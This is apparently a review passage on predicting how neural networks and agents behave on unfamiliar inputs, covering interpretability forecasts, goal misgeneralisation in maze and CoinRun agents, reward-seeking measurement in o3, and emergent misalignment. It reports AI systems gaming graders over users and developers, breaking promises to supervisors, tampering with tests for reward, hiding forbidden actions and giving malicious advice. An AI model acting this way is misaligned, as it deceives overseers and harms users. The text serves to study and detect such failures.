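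The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on conflict strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tends to lower accuracy on conflict strings. One possible reason is that a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on conflict strings. In the question networks, ablating the predictive heads changed conflict accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

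The ablations, which spread attention evenly, lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but they had large effects on many networks' answers to conflict strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. An investigator who dismissed a head as unimportant because ablating it changed nothing on familiar data could therefore be badly wrong about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but are less reliable on others.

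### Checking whether a known algorithm still works

A forecaster may want to know whether a network's answer to one particular input is right, rather than which rule the network follows. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly using the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their five tasks were comparing prices, working out which of two people a sentence refers to, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction.

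Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from an algorithm the model is known to use on familiar inputs. The price task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and outputs "yes" if both are true.

The researchers first locate each of the algorithm's intermediate results in the model's activations. For each result, they search for a set of directions along which copying the activations from one familiar prompt to another changes the model's answer exactly as swapping that result would change the algorithm's output.

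Suppose the model then receives a prompt with prices in lira, when all the familiar prompts used dollars. The item costs 6 lira and the limits are 4 and 9 lira. The researchers run the model on this prompt, save the activations for "above the lower limit", and insert them into runs on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. One such prompt asks whether $3 lies between $4 and $9. The normal answer is "no", but with "above the lower limit" inserted, the algorithm's answer becomes "yes", because $3 is below the upper limit.

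The score is the share of such insertions that give the answer the algorithm requires. If nine out of ten do, the model has probably computed a usable intermediate result from the lira prompt, and the researchers predict that its answer to that prompt is right. If only four out of ten do, they predict that the answer is more likely to be wrong. They test each intermediate result separately.

A faster method, *value probing*, needs no insertions. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict the intermediate result from the activations they have located. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. A prompt classified as "above the lower limit" with 99% confidence scores higher than one classified with 55% confidence, whose activations lie close to the boundary between the two values.

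Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two established ones. One uses the probability the model gives to its own output as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using activations at the end of the prompt. AUROC here is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. These are the results for four of their ten tests on altered prompts, with the best version of the confidence score in each case:

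| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| People: names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Multiple choice: distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction: rephrased prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests, and the researchers report that it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar price prompts, the probe predicted better, scoring 0.955 against 0.907. Changing the currency format cut the probe's score to 0.63, so a forecaster who had chosen a method based on familiar data would have chosen the wrong one. Value probing often did worse than the other methods that used causal features.

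Part of the advantage comes from which activations the researchers used. Averaged over the ten tests, the same kind of correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.78 when trained on the located variables, 0.71 when trained on the end of the prompt and 0.68 when trained on activations outside the located variables. In several tests, inserting the activations into other runs improved prediction much more than the choice of activations did.

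The method requires researchers to already know at least part of the algorithm, and the search for directions assumes that the model encodes the intermediate results linearly. In a task as simple as comparing prices, anyone who knows the algorithm can also work out the right answer. The method would be more valuable for questions whose answers are hard to check, but researchers usually know less about the mechanism in those cases. In the multiple-choice test, which covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers could use only the format that all the questions share, and the method's advantage over confidence was small.

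Counterfactual simulation also can't make a forecast until the input exists, because the model has to process it. A developer could use the method to flag doubtful answers, but not to predict before release which answers will be doubtful.

### Comparing circuits across kinds of image

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) predict how whole networks will rank by accuracy on a new kind of image. Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. A network trains on three of these styles, or *domains*, and the researchers predict its accuracy on the fourth.

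The prediction assumes that a robust network recognises a dog in much the same way in a photograph and in a cartoon. To find a network's circuit for dogs in one domain, the researchers switch off units one at a time and measure how much the score for "dog" changes on pictures of dogs. They keep the units with the largest effects and connect those that affect one another. They then calculate the similarity S between circuits from two domains. The *Circuit Alignment Score* (CAS) for c classes is

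CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − [1/(c(c − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Here Sᵢⱼ compares the circuit for class i in one domain with the circuit for class j in the other. The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. Suppose the only classes are dog and horse. If the dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 and the horse circuits 0.6, the first term is 0.7. If the two dog–horse similarities are 0.3 and 0.1, the second is 0.2, so CAS is 0.5. CAS is lower if the network's dog circuit changes from photographs to cartoons, or if its dog circuit in one domain resembles its horse circuit in the other.

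As the abstract says, the method uses no target-domain data, because its score compares circuits only between pairs of training domains. But it needs labelled images from several domains and small extra modules trained inside the network, although the abstract describes it as prediction "from a trained model's weights alone". With only one training domain there is nothing to compare, and the rank correlation with accuracy on new domains fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

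With three training domains, CAS had an average rank correlation of 0.88 across 48 networks. CKA, the best of the three standard measures of similarity between activations, reached 0.58. Accuracy on held-back images from the training domains was a stronger baseline, reaching 0.73 without using circuits. CAS had about the same advantage over this baseline on Office-Home, a dataset with 65 classes (0.82 against 0.68). On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, Banerjee and colleagues report an average of 0.79 against 0.62, although their six results for individual domains average 0.76.

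The circuits seem stable enough for this use. Two extractions from different images of the same domain differed by 0.10 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical, while circuits from different domains differed by 0.50. But the 48 networks also differed in architecture, training objective and regularisation, and the published comparison does not include a forecast from those settings alone. In the bracket study, such a forecast beat the one based on internals whenever the settings were familiar. CAS still ranked networks well within a single training objective or a single architecture, so it is not merely detecting one of these.

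The paper also proves a guarantee about rankings. Suppose one network's average CAS over all possible domains is higher than another's by m, and the difference varies between domains with standard deviation σ. A sample of M domains will put the two in the wrong order with a probability of at most

σ² / (M × m²)

If σ and m are equal, the limit is 33% for three domains and 3.3% for thirty. The guarantee requires the domains to be random draws from one distribution, and it covers only the ranking by CAS. The paper assumes that a network with higher accuracy on new domains will have a higher CAS, and supports this with experiments.

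That assumption could fail badly for a shortcut that works in every training domain. Suppose the depot has several suppliers, who all paint round parcels red and square ones blue. A sorter that goes by colour could use the same two distinct circuits for every supplier's parcels, which would give it a high CAS, but it would still send a red square parcel down the wrong chute.

### Whether a predictive feature must be causal

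The bracket and language-model studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that a feature can be useful for prediction whether or not it causes the behaviour. They compare this to the discovery in genetics that red hair is linked to painkiller tolerance, which is useful to know even if hair colour doesn't affect pain.

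The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they predict different things. The language-model study mostly follows one model across many inputs. A probe may learn a property that accompanies right answers on familiar prompts, and that correlation can fail when the prompts change. The bracket study compares many networks, and its predictive heads result from how each network learned. Whatever leads a network to check nesting also tends to produce these heads, so their presence can help predict its strategy even if they do nothing useful.

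That link was also weaker for networks trained with unfamiliar settings. A correlation measured across networks may fail for networks trained in a new way, just as one measured across inputs may fail on new inputs. Someone with hundreds of similar networks can measure how well a sign predicts behaviour, whether or not it causes that behaviour. This isn't possible with a single network, so there is more reason to look for features that the network uses.

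However, a feature that causally affects a network's answers on familiar data isn't necessarily a good predictor. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer activations strongly affected the model's answer but hardly predicted whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them easily whether its answer is right or wrong. In the chess studies described earlier, Leela's look-ahead similarly affected its moves without determining its final choice.

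Causal findings can also fail to carry over to new data. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests, which researchers identified in chat-formatted text but which did not generalise to ordinary web text. They want claims about a network's internals to be predictive as well as falsifiable and reproducible. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), identifies poor performance when the data shifts as the main limitation of the field's methods. Counterfactual simulation partly avoids this problem because it tests the activations that the new input produces.

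### How far this reaches large models

None of these methods can yet forecast whether a leading AI system would take a real opportunity to do serious harm. The bracket networks have at most about 153,000 weights and the question networks about 19 million. Developers can't train hundreds of copies of their largest model to learn which internal signs go with which behaviour. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models. Counterfactual simulation works on a model with 8 billion weights, but it needs a known algorithm for the task, and nobody has one for a decision such as whether to deceive a user. CAS needs labelled classes and several known domains.

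The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes Google DeepMind's change of direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team would concentrate on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

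Developers can learn less than before by reading what a model writes. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Anthropic already runs monitors that use text translations of a model's internal activity, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

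The team also hopes to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which is closer to forecasting than to monitoring. A monitor reads activations while the model handles an input, so it may catch a harmful action as it begins, but developers can't use it to predict before release which inputs will lead to one.

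## Agents whose trained goals come apart in new environments

The bracket networks gave one answer per string, so following the wrong rule produced one wrong label at a time. An agent takes many actions in a row, so if its strategy is aimed at the wrong goal, its skill at getting around obstacles helps it reach that goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways, one incompetent and one competent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a second player always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the agent's view was turned upside down, it got stuck, which was the incompetent failure. When its view was normal but the other player took a wrong route, the agent followed skilfully past the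 obstacles and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. In this competent failure, it scored worse than if it had stood still or moved at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names goal misgeneralisation as one way AI models acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

### The coin at the end of the level

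The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved the coin. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to its goal, because the agent can collect coins on its route without seeking them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference is small and may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

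"Go to the end wall" would also explain the behaviour, since the coin was always beside that wall in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "move right" better. However, the agent's component for estimating future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A forecast based on those estimates would have been that the agent would stop there.

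When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further.

An agent's goal may also lie between the intended one and the wrong one. In Shah and colleagues' grid game, apples earn reward, monsters take it away, and shields destroy monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around it, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected more apples than an agent with a pure preference for shields would have. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

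### Predicting when the mouse goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During one agent's training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, this agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which it would do.

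The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner often start the same and then separate at what the researchers call the *decision square*. A maze with a decision square is a conflict input for "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner". The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region. In the 5,239 that remained, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so a forecaster who always predicted "cheese" would be right equally often.

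Mini and colleagues tested 11 measurements of each maze, nearly all of them distances. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Three features had coefficients that kept the same sign across 2,000 random divisions of the data:

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy if dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
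| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

With all three features, the regression was right on 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to, which cuts the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. Dropping either of the last two features barely changes its accuracy because they are strongly correlated (0.886).

If a, b and c are the three features in the order of the table, the fitted model is

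log odds of reaching the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

The size of the coefficients suggests that each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average. On that assumption, the agent has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in an average maze. If the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 49%. If all three distances are one standard deviation longer, it falls to 24%. Mini and colleagues warn that the signs of the coefficients are more reliable than their sizes.

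This regression is the closest parallel among agents to the strategy-choice models of children's arithmetic, since it gives the probability of a strategy from features of the problem. But it was fitted to the trained agent's choices and uses no information about its training, whereas Siegler's simulations developed their preferences through practice. The test mazes also came from the same generator as those used for fitting, so the 82.4% is the accuracy for mazes of that kind. Accuracy could be lower in mazes with loops or two pieces of cheese.

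The same three features were useful for other agents. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks, including the main one. The networks' training regions ranged from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares. The coefficients for steps and for distance from the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

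The regression's outcome is only whether the agent reached the cheese, but the agent sometimes went to neither the cheese nor the corner. In their original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers say they first dismissed such mazes as exceptions because they expected to find just two goals. They later concluded that the agent's goals were richer than that.

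### Changing the target from inside

Mini and colleagues also looked for activations inside the network that indicate where the cheese is. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 × 16 values. In 11 channels, the high values appeared at the position of the cheese.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with activations from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry other information that affects the choice.

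The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, in one of these channels. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked best, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways.

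In another experiment, they recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations while the agent was choosing its route. Subtracting the difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The subtraction often had the same result as removing the cheese from the maze, so it may have hidden the cheese from the network without weakening any drive to seek it. The channels indicate where the cheese is, but a forecaster also needs to know how strongly the cheese's position will influence the agent's route compared with the corner. The regression addresses that question only through the agent's choices, without examining the network's internals.

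### Many drives or one goal

Turner and Quintin Pope had set out a general account of such behaviour in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as *shards*, "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that form through reinforcement. For example, if someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the thoughts that led to the joke become more likely to recur in similar situations.

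*Shard Theory*, an overview from a team working on the idea, applies it to neural networks as well as people. It claims that reward strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before it arrived. An agent therefore learns many proxies for reward, including any it can represent that earned it slightly more reward in training. Simple shards, as the theory calls these learned computations, are little more than triggered habits. More sophisticated shards can plan and bargain with one another over what the agent does. If they bargained perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if it were maximising a single blend of their aims. The overview describes the theory as a research programme that will probably not succeed.

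The opposing view is that training favours a single goal. It grew out of work on *mesa-optimisation*, in which a trained network itself searches for the actions that best serve an internal objective. Supporters expect more capable agents to fit this description better, because a planner with one objective can handle situations for which it has no learned habit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports signs of search-like planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, but an agent could also use planning to pursue several separate goals.

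When the cheese is in a new place in the maze, the simplest version of the unified view predicts that the agent will nearly always head for the same target, either the cheese or the corner, and that most exceptions will be navigation mistakes. Shard theory predicts that both targets will attract the agent, and that cheese will attract it most in situations like those in which it earned reward. In training, the agent made its clearest moves towards cheese when the cheese was both nearby and close to the corner.

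The regression fits shard theory's prediction and rules out a single fixed target for this agent. But the agent could still have one unchanging goal that includes both targets and makes its choice depend on the situation. Suppose it values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 8, and each step needed to reach a target reduces that target's value by 5%. If the corner is 10 steps away, it is worth 4.8. Cheese 5 steps away is worth 7.7, so the agent goes for the cheese, but cheese 20 steps away is worth only 3.6, so it goes for the corner.

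Such an agent's choices would depend on the number of steps and not on straight-line distance. The main network's choices seemed to depend on both, which counts against this simple version of a unified goal. But the straight-line effect is the least consistent of the three across the 13 networks. A better test would use pairs of mazes with the same number of steps to each target but different straight-line distances.

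The results also depend on which network is studied. Two other agents, trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square or in a 2 × 2 block there, never went for cheese outside the top-right region. They seem to have a single goal, although a shard theorist could say that they never formed a drive towards cheese. All of these networks are small, so their results can't show what training would produce in a far more capable agent.

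### Training on the cases that reveal the goal

By 2025, researchers had moved from demonstrating the problem to trying to prevent it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that ordinary training rewards good average performance. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets only within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce that agent.

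Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an alternative that uses *regret*, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes where ignoring it lowers the agent's score the most. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the permitted levels.

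Real training only approximates this ideal. In mazes with the cheese usually in the top-left corner, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods avoided this at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The best of them used the highest possible score on each level and could edit levels. It worked in all three test environments, even when the two goals led to different behavior in only one training level in 100,000.

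The same method did worse than ordinary training in one environment when it had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score so far. In that environment, the agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening chests. When chests are rare, an agent seldom gets close to the best possible score by chance.

The share of revealing levels that ordinary training needs varies by environment. About 10% were necessary in the corner mazes, 1% were enough when the cheese usually sat on a dish, and 2% were enough in CoinRun. Regret-based training requires correct rewards on the revealing levels and can't help developers who have no access to such levels.

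*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that the ambiguity in the parcel sorter example also applies to goals. If all we know about a training method is that it produces capable agents that behave optimally in training, we can't rule out an agent with a wrong goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. The proof doesn't show how likely this outcome is.

### Forecasting goals from the training history

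People can look for such a failure by reading the agent's policy, if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent crosses a grid with lava to reach a goal that is always in the top-right corner. Reading the tree showed that the agent could solve that layout but had not learned the general task. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, so the failure was at least partly a loss of competence.

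In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict agents' goals from their training alone. They trained 298 agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them in a second stage with another object. Some mazes also contained an object that earned no reward. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen.

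The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and features from the first stage kept their value after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature in the second goal gained less value than it otherwise would have.

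Brown and Young's model, *latent policy gradients*, reproduces these patterns. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its features, and the probability of choosing object A over object B is

P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training raises the value of the goal object towards a ceiling, and the features that are easiest to learn gain the most. Suppose the ceiling is 1.5 and shape always receives two-thirds of the increase:

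| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the last row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so the red ring's value rises by only another 1.0 before reaching the ceiling, and 0.67 of that goes to the ring shape. If this agent meets a blue cross and a blue ring, and blue has no value, it chooses the cross 48% of the time, the ring 34% and neither 18%. It prefers the shape from its first stage even though it was trained on rings more recently.

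The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents, and also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young measured its error by the KL divergence between predicted and actual choices. They compared it with simpler forecasts, first on held-out training histories and then on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents:

| Forecast | Held-out histories | Two-stage agents |
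|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |

The second column of results is the harder test, because the model had never been fitted to agents trained in two stages. Information about the first stage improved its predictions a lot. Information about the order of the stages helped much less, although order clearly affected some agents whose two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young also report that the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, but they measured this on the same data they used to fit the model.

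These results don't settle the dispute over shards. The agent ranks objects consistently, which suggests a single goal. But the ranking combines features that the agent learned to value at different times, as shard theory would predict.

Shape may not be as important to other agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Both studies used convolutional networks, a standard type for images. A forecaster would therefore have to measure which features matter for the particular network and objects. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per history, so they can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from chance differences between training runs.

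## Language models with conflicting trained tendencies

Brown and Young's agents were trained in at most two stages, each with one rewarded object. A large language model goes through many more stages. It first learns to continue text, and later training may reward it for helping users, being honest, refusing dangerous requests and getting high scores from a *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs in reinforcement learning. These tendencies usually lead to the same answer, but a forecaster needs to know which one prevails when they conflict.

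### The grader against the user and the developer

A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two, which they describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. (A belief is information that the model has absorbed and that can affect its output.) In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

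Prompts like this are unreliable tests because a model may disbelieve the claim or recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treat an invented fact as true. They used about 4,600 documents for each fact. The documents describe what someone prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour.

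The invented preferences concern harmless coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. A single preference can't show whom a model is trying to please, because a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them may have inferred that users want them too. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference after reading that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and used them.

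The researchers therefore gave the grader and a second party opposite preferences, and trained another copy of the model with the preferences reversed. With users as the second party, the measure is

grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where the rate is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. The main analysis uses log odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 100% has little room to rise. A rise from 96% to 99% then counts about as much as one from 50% to 80%.

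In this conflict test, the task stays the same and the conflict lies in what the model has learned about other parties. To check the test, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it pointed slightly towards the grader for the model trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. The gap still moved towards users, so the measure seems better for detecting a change than for showing which party a model follows when the gap is small.

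They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on tasks where tampering with the tests earned reward. The gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly.

### The drift during o3's training

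Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of o3 with no safety training. The parties they compared were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

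On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the first and last checkpoints. The gaps among the other three changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any party in the documents. On coding tasks combined with moral dilemmas, however, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader had gained on users.

They expected the same drift to affect honesty, and tested this with a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its work without it. In one set of documents the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

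| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is 16 points for the early checkpoint and 78 for the late one. A test involving falsified reports showed a similar pattern. The researchers had thus used results about quotation marks and loops to predict how a model would treat a promise, which is a different kind of conflict. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so nearly all of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty.

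The drift has other possible explanations. The late checkpoint mentioned the invented preferences more often in its written reasoning, so it may just have recalled them better. When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter removed almost 99% or more of the early checkpoint's answers, leaving little to compare. Longer reasoning and using log odds did not explain the result. The late checkpoint might also associate code more closely with graders than with users or executives. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so.

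The drift appeared in one training run of one model family, and vigji did not find it in Olmo 3, so other runs may not produce it. A commenter on the forum post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* expects safety training to strengthen the leadership's influence, but notes that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader despite its safety training. A gap of zero in a new model would be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked.

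Their definition also covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim. The two would behave alike under supervision but might differ without it. The gap can therefore help predict what the model will do when it expects a grader, but it provides little evidence about what the model would do if it expected none.

### Ranking values by dilemmas

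In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, to rank 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and care. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and identified the values behind each action.

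Chiu and colleagues count each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action over the values behind the other action. They convert these wins into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In the standard version of Elo, a value rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the contests between them.

The models ranked values differently when asked directly than when they had to choose between them. The rank correlation between stated and revealed values was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models put privacy 14th when asked and first when they had to choose. The revealed rankings were also more consistent across subjects than the stated rankings were across wordings of the question.

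To see whether values go with risky behaviour, the researchers calculated

relative risk = P(risky behaviour | value supports the action) / P(risky behaviour | value doesn't support it)

For power-seeking, the figure was 0.22 for truthfulness and 2.89 for creativity. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks of the same actions. It is unlikely to label an action both "truthful" and "deceptive", so some of these associations may only reflect what the words mean.

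HarmBench provides a better test, because it measures whether models comply with harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and biological weapons, which the dilemmas don't cover. Chiu and colleagues compared the Elo ratings of 28 models with their published HarmBench scores. Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations:

| Value | Rank correlation with safety on HarmBench |
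|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

These correlations are moderate, and even the strongest accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the models' ranks. Testing 16 values at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average, and only sustainability would clearly pass a strict correction for multiple testing. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so there are fewer than 28 independent cases. The results suggest that value rankings contain some information about behaviour elsewhere, but not enough to predict what a given model will do with a given request.

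A single ranking also averages over situations that may need different forecasts. Across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher on average when an action affected people than when it affected other AI systems, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower. A forecaster needs to know the features of the situation as well as the overall preference, as in the mouse and cheese example.

### Narrow training with broad effects

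A small amount of further training can change which tendency prevails on many subjects unrelated to that training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Nobody forecast this result, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it was discovered by accident.

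At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and also produced it by training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini.

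A model that gave bad advice about cars and otherwise behaved as before would also have fit the training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the broader change to pretraining, in which the model learned to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the loss by making bad car advice more probable, but it also makes the model behave badly in other conversations.

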